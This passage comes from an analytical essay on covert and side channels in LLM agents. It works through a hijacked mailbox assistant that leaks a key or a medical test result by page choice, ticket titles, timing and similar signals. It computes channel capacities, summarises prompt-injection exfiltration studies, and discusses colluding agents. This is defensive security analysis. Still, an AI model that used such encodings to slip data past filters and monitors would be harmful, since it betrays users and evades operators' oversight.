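Filters that inspected the content of requests also stopped every leak. Oddly, the agent made no attempts at all when the filter looked for random-seeming strings. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when the filter is active, but a filter that only checks finished requests would give the model no reason to change its first attempt. The zero may be due more to how the researchers counted attempts than to the filter.

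The 88% figure does not carry over to the strongest commercial models. The setup favoured the attacker, with the private data directly in the context and very few instructions from the developer. Lan and colleagues argue that better models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The much lower success rates in the public competition described earlier are evidence against this, although the competition used different tasks. The leak route does carry over. Once an injection works, an agent that can fetch any address can leak its data through a type of request it makes all the time.

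The user does not see the attack, but it is not covert in the sense of the US criteria, because no rule in the basic setup stopped the agent from contacting the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues did not test leaks through timing or through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, so the experiment does not measure how well an agent could use a narrower channel.

### Hidden data in permitted messages

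If an operator restricts where an agent can send data and checks what it sends, an attacker has to hide the stolen data in output that passes the check. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages on condition that he can read them. They have to write messages that look innocent to him but carry a hidden meaning for each other.

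Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel and found examples in digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. In a simple case from Millen, a sender who may sign with either of two keys can signal one bit by choosing between them. The warden sees a valid signature either way. A sender can do something similar whenever several messages would be acceptable.

Millen distinguishes information hiding from a covert channel by whether the two parties are allowed to communicate. In information hiding they are, but someone censors the content, while the programs at either end of a covert channel are not allowed to communicate at all. The terms do not always follow this rule. People called smuggling data in the headers of network packets a network covert channel, mostly because the term "information hiding" did not exist yet.

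Removing a covert channel may slow the system or break a few programs, but removing a legitimate channel means losing the output itself. The mailbox assistant, for example, can't do its job without creating tickets. A filter on outgoing tickets is in the warden's position. It can reject a ticket that contains the key, but it has no grounds for rejecting one of two equally suitable titles, even if the agent chose between them according to the first bit of the key.

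### Side channels in model services

Each leak so far has had a sender, even if the sender is an agent that an attacker has hijacked. By Kemmerer's definition, using a storage or timing channel requires collusion between a party that has the information and one that should not have it. The first party may be a malicious program acting without its user's knowledge.

A side channel needs no such cooperation, because nobody intends the observable effect as a signal. Crowell and colleagues cite Paul Kocher's work on cryptographic software, which showed that an observer can work out secret values from how long certain operations take, since the running time depends on those values.

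Researchers have measured at least two side channels in language model services. One comes from prompt caching. Agents repeatedly send long prompts that begin the same way, so many providers store and reuse the results of processing that beginning. Replies start sooner when the beginning of the prompt is cached. If customers share one cache, one customer can submit a guess and learn from the delay whether another has recently sent a prompt that began that way.

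In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues compared commercial services' response times for prompts that might be cached with those for new prompts, and used statistical tests to decide whether the difference was real. They found caches shared among all customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers reported the problem. The method is best at confirming a guess, since the beginning of the prompt has to match exactly. But if a partial match also speeds up the response, an attacker can guess a little at a time.

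The other side channel is the size of encrypted network packets. Encryption hides a reply's content but not its approximate length. Chat services often send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, so the sequence of packet sizes follows the lengths of the words. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used this traffic alone to accurately reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%.

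Some services send several tokens at a time, which hides the length of each one. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* (November 2025) that the pattern of packet sizes and timings can still reveal the topic. They trained classifiers to distinguish conversations about money laundering, a sensitive subject, from unrelated traffic, and tested 28 models from major providers. The classifiers often scored above 98% of the maximum on a measure of how well they find the target conversations without raising false alarms.

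They also estimated what an eavesdropper would find if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged was a real match, but it found only 5% to 20% of the matches. Adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups and inserting extra packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

These studies measured accidental leaks. A hijacked agent could probably use the same effects on purpose, which would make them covert channels if the policy forbids the leak. Packet sizes and timings would be the easier effects to control, since the model determines how much it writes. Crowell and colleagues describe a precedent, a device called Keyboard JitterBug. It records what someone types and leaks it by slightly varying when each keystroke reaches the computer. Anyone who can watch the computer's network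 traffic during an interactive session can recover the text from these variations.

The prompt cache would be harder for an agent to use. The outsider has to reproduce the beginning of the prompt, and an agent's prompt soon includes private text the outsider does not know. An agent that can start fresh model calls, for example to hand a subtask to another model, would have more control over what enters the cache. The provider can close this route to outsiders by giving each customer a separate cache.

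### The mailbox assistant's channels

The mailbox attacker has access to the ticket tracker and one site's log and can send mail, but can't watch the user's network traffic or share a cache with the user. The table lists seven channels that might be open to this attacker, some only if the tools have particular features.

| Channel | What the assistant can vary | What the attacker observes | Kind | How it could leak without hijacking |
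|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request address | The text of the address, if the fetcher accepts any address on an allowed site | The full address in the site's log | Legitimate | The assistant puts private search terms in the address |
| Choice of page | Which of the site's 1,000 pages it requests | The page in the log | Legitimate | The page reflects the subject of the user's mail |
| Ticket text | The title and description | The ticket | Legitimate | The assistant quotes a private message |
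| Ticket count | How many tickets it creates | The number of new tickets | Storage | A busy week produces more tickets |
| Read markers | Which messages it marks as read | A receipt, if the mail system sends them | Storage | The receipt confirms that someone processed the message |
| Error returns | Whether it locks a ticket, if the tracker allows that | Whether an attempt to edit the ticket fails | Storage | The assistant locks tickets about urgent mail |
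| Delay | When it makes a request or creates a ticket | The times in the log and the tracker | Timing | A long mailbox takes longer to search |

The row on error returns adapts a standard example from UT Austin's lecture slides *Covert Channels II*. A low-security program tries to reach a high-security resource and gets the error "not found" or "access denied". A high-security program can send one bit per attempt by creating or removing the resource.

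Some of the classifications are debatable. The choice of page would count as a storage channel if the operator did not already want the assistant to fetch pages, because the site's log is shared state that the assistant alters. The number of tickets could count as a legitimate output if the tracker exists partly to show how much work there is. The delay, like the disk arm, could be classed as storage or timing, because the attacker reads the times from a stored log and may not need a clock when the request is made.

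Whether the last four rows are covert channels depends on the operator's rules. If the harness enforces a rule that nothing in the user's mail may affect what outsiders can see, all four violate it and are covert channels in the standard sense. The first three rows also violate it, but as misuse of legitimate outputs. Without such a rule, the attacker can ask for the key in a ticket and doesn't need the other channels in the table.

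A hijacked assistant could use all seven on purpose, given the features in the table. But the medical test result can leak without hijacking. Suppose the assistant reads a positive result and, to help the user, fetches a page about treatment from the site whose log the attacker can see. The attacker then has good evidence of the result, even though there was no planted instruction and every request went to an approved site.

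## How to calculate what a channel can carry

Lampson's fallback was to limit what the owner can learn. To do that, an operator needs to know how much information each channel can carry. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication gives a way to calculate this.

### Mutual information and capacity

Let X be the signal the sender chooses and Y what the receiver observes. Before looking, the receiver's uncertainty about X is its entropy, H(X). After looking, some uncertainty may remain, and H(X|Y) is its average size. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

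I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The receiver gains all H(X) bits if Y always reveals X, because no uncertainty about X remains, and gains nothing if Y is independent of X.

The result depends on how often the sender uses each signal. An agent that requests the same page every time tells the site's owner nothing, however many pages the site has. The capacity is therefore the largest mutual information over all the frequencies the sender could choose:

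C = max I(X;Y)

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) explain in *Covert Channels* that only the sender's choices matter here, because the sender can't change the noise and the receiver just waits for signals. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the two parties like if the message is long enough, and that no code can do this above capacity.

The agent that marks 50% of its tickets as urgent to signal a 0 and 60% to signal a 1 has a channel capacity of about 0.0073 bits per ticket, so sending a 128-bit key takes at least 17,500 tickets. Counting the urgent tickets in blocks of 400, one block per bit, would take 51,200 tickets and still get about one bit in fifty wrong. Better coding can bring the total much closer to the minimum, so an operator should calculate the capacity and not just test one obvious way of using the channel.

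Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, showed how to treat a whole computer system as a channel, with everything that other users do counting as noise. His example is a machine that stores a single bit. Any user can flip the bit, and the receiver can read it. If the other users flip it an even number of times with probability q, the capacity is

C = 1 − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability q. When nobody else is active, the sender gets a full bit through each time the receiver looks. At q = 0.9 the capacity is 0.53 bits, and at q = 0.5 it is zero.

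The machine violates noninterference in all of these cases, because a flip by the sender changes what the receiver sees. Millen proved that noninterference implies zero information flow if the sender acts independently of the other users, and the example shows that the converse is false. He calls noninterference pessimistic because it assumes the attacker may know or control what everyone else does. That caution is reasonable for agents too, since a hidden coin flip protects a key bit only while the attacker can't find out how the coin landed.

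### Bits per use and bits per second

Capacity can be in bits per use of the channel or in bits per second. If every use takes the same time, one figure is just the other divided by that time. If some signals take longer than others, the sender has to weigh information against time, and the capacity per second is

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)

where E(T) is the average time a signal takes. The frequencies that give the most bits per use may not give the most bits per second.

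The channel's rate also depends on how often the receiver looks. Millen notes that a receiver who looks too often will usually do so before the sender has had time to do anything. One who looks rarely may get plenty of information each time but very little per second.

Older texts, including the US criteria, say "bandwidth" where they mean capacity. Moskowitz and Kang object that bandwidth already has a meaning in communication theory, which is the range of frequencies that a continuous signal occupies. Shannon's formula for a signal of bandwidth W and power P, with noise of power N, is

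C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz can carry about 29,900 bits per second if the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, but only 3,000 if the two are equally strong. Its capacity depends partly on its bandwidth, and a choice among web pages has no bandwidth in this sense.

Capacity has a limitation of its own, which is that it describes the long run and can say little about a short message.

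### A channel with short and long signals

*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes two programs that take turns on one processor, where each job takes one tick, a fixed unit of time. Only one program has access to secrets. If it submits no job, the other program's job finishes after one tick. If it does submit a job, the other program's job has to wait and finishes after two ticks. The program with secrets can therefore send the other a short signal or a long one.

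To find the capacity, count the different messages that fill exactly t ticks. Every message begins with either a short signal, which leaves t − 1 ticks to fill, or a long one, which leaves t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

The counts for one tick onwards are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 89 at ten ticks. Choosing one of 89 messages conveys about 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bits per tick. As t grows, the count comes to increase by the same factor x with every tick, so N(t) is close to A·xᵗ for some constant A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A·xᵗ gives

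1/x + 1/x² = 1

The positive solution is x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, and the capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per tick.

The sender reaches this rate by using the short signal more often than the long one. If both are equally common, each signal carries one bit and takes 1.5 ticks on average, which gives 0.67 bits per tick. If 62% of signals are short, each carries only 0.96 bits on average but takes 1.38 ticks, which gives 0.69 bits per tick.

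Noise enters when an innocent program at the secret level submits a job at the wrong moment and turns a short signal into a long one. Nothing turns a long signal into a short one. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity of such a channel is still the logarithm of the root of a three-term equation. For signals of one and two ticks it works out as

a/x + 1/x² = 1

where a is 1 without noise and falls as the noise grows. If one short signal in ten comes out long, a is about 0.70 and the capacity drops to 0.49 bits per tick. If half of them do, a is 0.25 and the capacity is 0.18 bits per tick, so about a quarter of it survives even then.

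### Two channels on Secure Xenix

On a real system, the time a signal takes can also depend on the signal before it. Gligor presents a method of Millen's for this case and applies it to Secure Xenix, a security-hardened operating system of the UNIX family:

1. Draw a graph of the states the shared resource can be in. An arrow leads from one state to the next for each signal, 0 or 1.
2. Measure how long each arrow takes. This includes the sender's request, the receiver's request, anything needed to reset the resource, and two switches between programs.
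3. Write one counting equation for each state, in the same way as for the short and long signals.
4. Solve the equations together. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest solution for x.

Two states are enough for most channels because the state usually depends only on the last signal. If T₀₁ is the time a signal takes when it moves the resource from state 0 to state 1, and likewise for the others, the equations reduce to

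(1 − x^(−T₀₀)) (1 − x^(−T₁₁)) = x^(−(T₀₁ + T₁₀))

One of the two channels uses the system's table of files in use, which engineers call the inode table. The sender either fills the last slot or leaves room, and the receiver finds out by trying to open a file. The other is the directory channel described earlier, in which the sender adds or removes a file and the receiver tries to delete the directory. Adding up the times that Gligor lists for each step gives these totals:

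| Signal | File table (ms) | Directory (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays full, or stays non-empty | 18.0 | 3,026 |
| Full to not full, or non-empty to empty | 18.4 | 468 |
| Stays not full, or stays empty | 18.2 | 446 |
| Not full to full, or empty to non-empty | 30.0 | 3,056 |

For the file table, Millen's method gives 47.63 bits per second. A simpler formula by Tsai and Gligor averages the times and assumes that all four cases are equally common:

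B = 1 / (Tᵣ + Tₛ + 2T_cs)

Here Tᵣ is the average time to read the resource and reset it, Tₛ is the average time to set it, and T_cs is the time to switch between programs. For the file table, this gives 1 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6) per millisecond, or 47.28 bits per second. The two results are close because three of the four times are nearly equal.

For the directory, the formula gives 0.572 bits per second. Gligor prints 0.512 for Millen's method, but that must be a mistake, because a sender who uses 0s and 1s equally often achieves 0.572, and the channel's maximum rate can't be lower than that. Solving the equation with the times in the table gives about 0.74 bits per second, or 30% more than the formula.

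The larger gap comes from the failed deletions, which take about three seconds, while a successful one takes 0.18 seconds. The designers presumably added a delay to the error. A sender who knows this will use the slow signal less often, and the simple formula doesn't account for that. Gligor warns that Millen's method gives higher results in such cases, and recommends it partly for that reason.

Both methods deliberately leave out noise from other programs. According to an analysis that Gligor cites, this noise can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but nobody can rely on it, since a workstation may have only one user. To find the most a channel could carry, evaluators have to assume that only the sender and receiver are running. Gligor also tells evaluators to ignore the time the two parties need to synchronize, because they agree on a procedure in private and no one else can predict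 it. To measure the maximum rate, evaluators should also pick the fastest requests that work and use the shortest switching time they find in many repetitions.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US criteria for secure computers, often called the Orange Book, include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which gives developers three threshold rates. The last column shows how long it would take to send a 128-bit key at each rate.

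| Rate | Status under the guideline | Reason | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; such systems should not have one | Many terminals of the time ran at about this speed | 1.3 seconds |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments | Removing slow channels can cost too much performance | About 2 minutes |
| Above 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit its use, where possible | Auditing need not slow the system down | About 21 minutes |

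The file table falls between the top two thresholds and could leak the key in under three seconds. The directory channel, at 0.74 bits per second, would count as acceptable if the system could audit it, and it would take about three minutes to leak the key.

These thresholds are a compromise between security and performance. The highest threshold was chosen because a system can hardly be called secure if it leaks data as fast as an ordinary terminal displays it. The guideline does not relate the thresholds to the size of the secret.

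### What the mailbox assistant could leak

When the attacker sees each signal without error and every signal takes about the same time, the capacity in bits per use is the base-2 logarithm of the number of signals the attacker can tell apart. Choosing one of 1,000 pages carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, as much as a bill with 1,000 possible amounts. Thirteen fetches carry 129.6 bits, so the attacker can learn the whole key from 13 lines in a log. At one fetch every ten seconds, the rate is just under 1 bit per second, which is acceptable in most environments under the Orange Book.

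The order of events can carry data even if the events are fixed. Suppose a task always requires the same ten distinct calls and the attacker can see their order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so each task can carry up to 21.8 bits, and six such tasks would be enough for the key. The 129.6 bits for 13 fetches already include the order in which the pages appear in the log, so adding bits for order to that figure would count them twice. If the attacker could see only which 13 different pages the agent had fetched, and not the order, the limit would be about 97 bits.

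Free text has by far the largest range. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, gives a limit of 6 bits per character for one common way of writing data as text, so 22 characters could hold the key. But a ticket with a random-looking string would stand out. If the ticket has to look like one the assistant would normally write, the limit is the entropy of its normal tickets. The table shows other cases, with assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

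| Channel | Signals the attacker can tell apart | Bits per use | Uses needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of page | 1,000 pages | 9.97 | 13 fetches |
| Order of ten fixed calls | 3,628,800 orders | 21.8 | 6 tasks |
| Ticket title | 16 equally natural titles | 4 | 32 tickets |
| Ticket count | 0 to 7 tickets a day | 3 | 43 days |
| Delay | 4 lengths of delay | 2 | 64 requests |
| Locked ticket | Locked or not | 1 | 128 attempts |

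These figures are upper bounds, and several things lower them in practice. For example, the model may make mistakes when it turns the key into page requests. If one fetch in ten goes to a random wrong page, the capacity falls from 9.97 to 8.50 bits per fetch, and the attacker needs at least 16 fetches instead of 13. If half go wrong, the attacker needs at least 33. Occasional errors therefore give little protection, although a real code for such a short message would need somewhat more fetches than these minimums.

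If the harness repeats a request after a timeout, the attacker sees an extra fetch and may lose their place in the message. Retries most affect channels that encode data in the number of requests, because each retry changes that number. Calls that run in parallel can also arrive in a different order from the one the model chose.

The attacker may also receive fewer than 9.97 bits per fetch, because that figure assumes that the attacker can distinguish all 1,000 pages and tell the assistant's requests from those of other visitors. If the attacker saw only which of 20 sections a page belonged to, each fetch would carry 4.3 bits and sending the key would take 30 fetches. The operator usually can't find out what the attacker sees, so it is safer to use the higher figure.

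### Measured rates in agents

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures channels of this type in agents that browse the web. The attacker runs a website and gets a link to it onto a page that the agent visits. The site offers four references on different subjects, only one of which matches what the agent is looking for. The researchers connected the four options to six kinds of signal in turn and measured how often the attacker could work out which subject the agent wanted.

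The first three columns of figures in the table are their measurements, and the last two are estimates based on those measurements. If four options are equally likely and a guess is right with probability a, the guess conveys at least 2 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3 bits. Multiplying this bound by the share of rounds that produced any signal gives a lower bound on the bits per round.

| Signal | Rounds with a signal | Correct guesses | Seconds per round | Bits per round, at least | Bits per second, at least |
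|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent follows | 98.7% | 93.8% | 6.4 | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Whether a request arrives | 95.8% | 89.6% | 12.6 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Number of requests | 90.2% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Order of requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 14.2 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Amount downloaded | 41.5% | 62.4% | 9.3 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Delay between requests | 87.3% | 58.6% | 26.5 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

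By this estimate, the choice of link is about 20 times as fast as the delay and also the most reliable. Liang and colleagues attribute the weak results for timing to varying network delays, and those for number and order to the agents' planning and request handling. At 0.24 bits per second, 128 bits would take about nine minutes.

That comparison is limited because the experiment did not leak a key. The agents picked links that suited their task, and the site's owner learned what the task was about. The results are most relevant to leaks without hijacking, such as the assistant that fetches a page about treatment after reading a positive test result.

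When the researchers raised the number of links from 4 to 16, the theoretical limit doubled from 2 bits to 4, but correct guesses fell from 93.8% to 50%, and the guaranteed information per choice fell from about 1.57 bits to 1.05. With overlapping subjects, correct guesses fell from 62% to 13%. An agent that follows its interests would therefore probably reveal far less than 9.97 bits by choosing among 1,000 pages. This reduction does not apply to a hijacked agent following instructions to fetch particular pages, a case the experiment did not test.

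Research on watermarking agents also helps show how much data an agent's choices can hide without looking unusual. A watermark is an identifier that an agent's owner hides in its sequence of actions, so that the owner can later prove where the sequence came from. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model for the probability of each possible next action, then makes the random choice in a way that encodes part of the identifier without changing those probabilities. The hidden data can't exceed the entropy of the choice, so a step where the agent is nearly certain what to do carries almost nothing.

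On ToolBench, a set of tasks that require software tools, the agent carried an average of 0.49 bits per step and 4.93 bits per task. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it carried about 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step and 25 to 28 bits per task. At the ToolBench rate, sending a 128-bit key would take about 26 tasks. An attacker who doesn't need the log to look normal could send the key in 13 page fetches.

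In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) obtained higher figures on ToolBench with five open models. The entropy of the agents' tool choices was 1.32 to 1.99 bits per step, of which 1.01 to 1.51 were usable. Making the watermark survive the renaming of tools used up about half of the usable bits. They calculated that a 128-bit identifier needs at least 422 steps when 0.632 bits per step are usable and 11.7% of the bits are wrong.

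The two studies may differ partly because of how they measured the probabilities. Ji and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to state probabilities and found that the resulting entropies had a correlation of only 0.13. An operator who measured an agent's entropy one way could therefore get a limit that another method would not confirm.

Both studies also give the receiver advantages that the mailbox attacker lacks. In both, the watermark's owner has a secret key and a log of the agent's actions. The AgentMark decoder also needs a record of what the agent saw at each step. When Huang and colleagues gave the decoder reworded versions of that material, it recovered the right bits on only 17% of steps. The mailbox attacker has one site's log and the ticket tracker, and doesn't know what else was in the assistant's context when the assistant chose a page.

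## Why a slow leak can still do full harm

A channel can have zero capacity and still deliver a short message perfectly. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. The nth bit takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ ticks, so the first n bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in all. The average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick

which falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. But the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks.

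If a tick is one second, 10 bits take 17 minutes, 20 bits take 12 days and 30 bits take 34 years. The 128-bit key in the mailbox example would take about 10³¹ years, so the zero fairly describes the threat to the key. But the operator can't use it to judge the threat to the medical test result, which needs only one bit and arrives in the first second.

Their other example is a channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero. If those were 100 bits of the 128-bit key, the attacker would have 28 bits left to find, or about 268 million possibilities. An ordinary computer can try that many if the attacker has some way to check a guess.

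An operator could create such a channel by accident. Suppose the harness makes the assistant wait one second before its first page request and doubles the wait before each later one. The page channel then has a capacity of zero bits per second, but each request still carries almost ten bits. The attacker could get the whole key in 13 requests, which take 8,191 seconds, or under two and a half hours.

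### Length, time and fidelity

Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers use a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. It specifies whether the operator will tolerate a leak of n bits within time τ at a fidelity of ρ percent. They wanted the criterion to be stricter for more sensitive data but did not suggest values for any real system. The mailbox example shows how much the values depend on the secret.

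How slow a leak can be and still do full harm depends on how long the secret stays valuable. If the user replaces the key every 30 days, a channel slower than one bit every 5.6 hours can't deliver the whole key before it expires. That rate is about 2,000 times lower than the lowest rate at which the Orange Book recommends auditing. The same channel would deliver the test result within a day, and a diagnosis may stay sensitive for the rest of the patient's life.

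Copying errors also matter differently for the two secrets. An attacker who counts urgent tickets in blocks of 400 gets about one bit in fifty wrong, so a copy of the key would contain two or three errors. Only about 350,000 keys differ from that copy in three bits or fewer, and the attacker could try them all, so the copy is almost as useful as an exact one.

How much an attacker learns about the test result from an unreliable signal depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time and reads "positive". If half of all patients test positive, the attacker can be 90% sure that this patient did. If only 1% do, the chance is only about 8%, because most "positive" signals are errors about patients who tested negative. Three independent "positive" signals raise it to 88%. So noise gives a rare diagnosis some protection, but a few repetitions remove most of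 it.

### The chance of guessing the secret

Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), measures a leak by how much it helps an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. The best guess is the most probable value, so the attacker succeeds with probability

V = max p

which Smith calls the vulnerability of the secret. The min-entropy is −log₂ V. For a random 128-bit key it is 128 bits, the same as the ordinary entropy. The min-entropy leakage is

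L = log₂ (V after / V before)

where V after is the attacker's average chance of success once they have seen the output. By this definition, L leaked bits multiply the chance of a correct guess by 2ᴸ.

The number of outputs that the attacker can tell apart sets a limit on L. If there are N of them, Smith's formula for V after is a sum with one term for each output y:

V after = Σ max p(x) P(y|x)

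The maximum in each term is over the possible secrets x. No term can exceed V before, so V after is at most N times V before, and L is at most log₂ N. This limit holds for any secret and any method of encoding it. Smith proved that the leakage is exactly log₂ N if all secrets are equally likely and the secret alone determines the output.

The table applies the limit to the key and to a test result that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

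| Bits leaked | Best chance of guessing the key | Best chance of guessing the test result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 50% |
| 1 | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 100% |
| 10 | 2⁻¹¹⁸ | 100% |
| 100 | 2⁻²⁸ | 100% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% |

Smith prefers this measure to mutual information, which can make a dangerous program look safer than a harmless one. Two of his example programs show this for a 128-bit secret key. One outputs the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs a fixed value. The other always outputs the last 17 bits of the key.

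| Program | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the whole key for one key in eight | 16.2 bits | 125 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Always outputs the last 17 bits | 17 bits | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |

An agent that obeys an injected instruction one time in eight, and then sends the whole 128-bit key, is much like the first program. It leaks 16 bits on average, but no operator would regard the key as still having 112 bits of protection.

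*Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) describes a long-standing debate over whether Shannon entropy or min-entropy is the better measure of leakage. Neither deals well with a rare diagnosis. If 1% of patients test positive, learning a patient's exact result raises the attacker's average chance of guessing it only from 99% to 100%. The min-entropy leakage is therefore less than 0.02 bits, and the Shannon leakage is 0.08 bits. Both are averages, so they hide how much a patient who tests positive loses.

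Smith accepts that one number can't describe every threat, and his example applies to agents. Suppose a hijacked agent answers yes/no questions about a 128-bit key, so that each answer leaks one bit by his measure. After 128 answers, the attacker has the whole key if each question asked for the next bit, but only a 129 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it if each question tested one guess. The harm therefore depends on the questions as well as the number of answers.

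### Strategic confinement

Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on capacity leaves this choice open, and that an intelligent sender will use it. He calls the result the strategic confinement problem. The argument keeps Lampson's customer, service and owner, and has four premises:

1. Some reliable signalling remains, because the operator can't remove every channel and keep a useful system.
2. The service and the owner can both reason. The service can work out which fact in the customer's data would do the most damage, and the owner can work out which fact the service is likely to have sent.
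3. They share common knowledge about the world. This gives them Schelling points, which are choices that separate parties expect each other to make without having discussed them.
4. The data contains a damaging fact with low entropy, such as whether a borrower is likely to default, and both parties recognise it as the one to send.

Shared expectations have then already settled which fact the service will send, so the channel only has to carry its value. In the extreme case, that takes one bit. The harm may also go beyond disclosure. If the owner has prepared a plan that depends on the answer, such as selling shares before bad news comes out, a one-bit signal can trigger it.

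One objection is that this is only data compression, with shared knowledge serving as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt replies that confinement theory already allows for any code. His concern is that the sender chooses what the compressed message keeps according to the damage it will do. He credits Robert Aumann's 1974 work on game theory with the idea that small signals can have large effects. He also acknowledges that researchers on information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker, but in their models the analyst specifies that value in advance, while here the agents choose which fact to leak.

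The paper, from June 2026, is conceptual and reports no experiments, although an appendix collects other researchers' evidence for its premises. Nobody seems to have published a reply by early October.

### Which premises a hijacked agent needs

A slow leak can do full harm even if the sender doesn't choose the damaging fact, as long as someone does. Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record. But the owner of Lampson's service may have written the program, and an owner who wants credit scores can write one that sends them.

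Reasoning by the sender does matter if the attacker doesn't know what the data contains. The mailbox attacker could ask the assistant to find the most damaging fact and send that. The attacker would then need to learn both which fact it was and its value. If the assistant might pick any of 1,000 yes/no facts, naming one takes about ten bits, so shared expectations about which fact it would pick save roughly one page request. That saving matters on a channel limited to a few bits, but not on one that can carry a whole key.

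The attacker can avoid even that by putting the question in the planted text. The email can state which fact to send and how to signal it, and limits on what leaves the agent don't apply to incoming mail. The attacker and the agent then need to share only a language that the model understands.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this type. The researchers put a random nine-digit identity number, about 30 bits, in the context of a personal assistant, and the planted text determined what the assistant should send and how. The attacker recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model disclosed the number when asked for it directly. Gemini never wrote the number in plain text, but Claude also did so in 69 of its 70 trials, and a filter that searched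 everything the model wrote could have caught nearly all of those.

The same researchers also found leaks when the model wasn't deliberately sending information. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 facts about a user, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it carry out routine tasks. A classifier trained on the model's output judged whether a particular fact had been in the context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly flagged 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked for the facts in the text itself detected 8% and wrongly flagged 2%. When the classifier was set to wrongly flag only 2% as well, it detected 14%.

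Those results are modest, since they come from one user's profile and the test measured only whether a fact was present, not its value. They still weaken the premise that the sender must be strategic, because here the receiver chose what to look for. An accidental leak is likely to be much fainter than a deliberate one, since nothing makes the model devote its output to the fact the attacker wants.

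Common knowledge matters more when nobody can plant instructions, for example when two agents from different companies collude without outside prompting. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settle on the same choices in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work in which agents' ability to agree on compatible schemes seems to depend on shared material and repeated contact. The evidence for this premise is therefore weaker than for the others, but the mailbox attacker doesn't depend on it.

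Whether a damaging low-entropy fact exists depends on the data. The test result in the mailbox is one, but no single bit of the key does noticeable harm. The key is unusual, though, because most private records contain the answers to many damaging yes/no questions, such as whether someone is pregnant or looking for another job. Even if a mailbox contains millions of bits of information, an attacker may need only a few.

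### When a capacity limit still limits harm

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if the operator can also show at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

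The condition about the sender is not enough for the mailbox assistant, because the attacker can make the choice and put the result in an email. The condition about common knowledge fails for the same reason, unless the operator can keep strangers' text away from the agent.

The condition about entropy is the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or intelligence. It has to cover everything the agent sends while the secret matters, not just one message. If the operator limits the assistant to 20 bits in total, or about two page requests, the attacker's chance of guessing the key is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸. That limit protects the key but not the test result. A leak budget like the one *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) proposes for Amazon's agent software has the same weakness because it limits the number of bits leaked, not the harm they do.

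A total leak smaller than the entropy of the fact can still be too large. A channel that carries only 0.53 bits can let the attacker guess a yes/no fact correctly 90% of the time when both answers are equally likely. To guarantee that the attacker is right no more than 51% of the time, the operator would have to keep the total leak below about 0.0003 bits. One page request can carry more than 30,000 times as much. Schroeder de Witt himself comes close to this stricter requirement when he says that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which for a strategic sender means removing the channel and not just slowing it down.

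## Why closing channels one by one rarely succeeds

An operator has to find a channel before removing it. Kemmerer's 1983 paper, which supplied the broader definition of "covert", also introduced the shared resource matrix, a method for finding channels that analysts can apply to anything from source code to a user manual.

### The shared resource matrix

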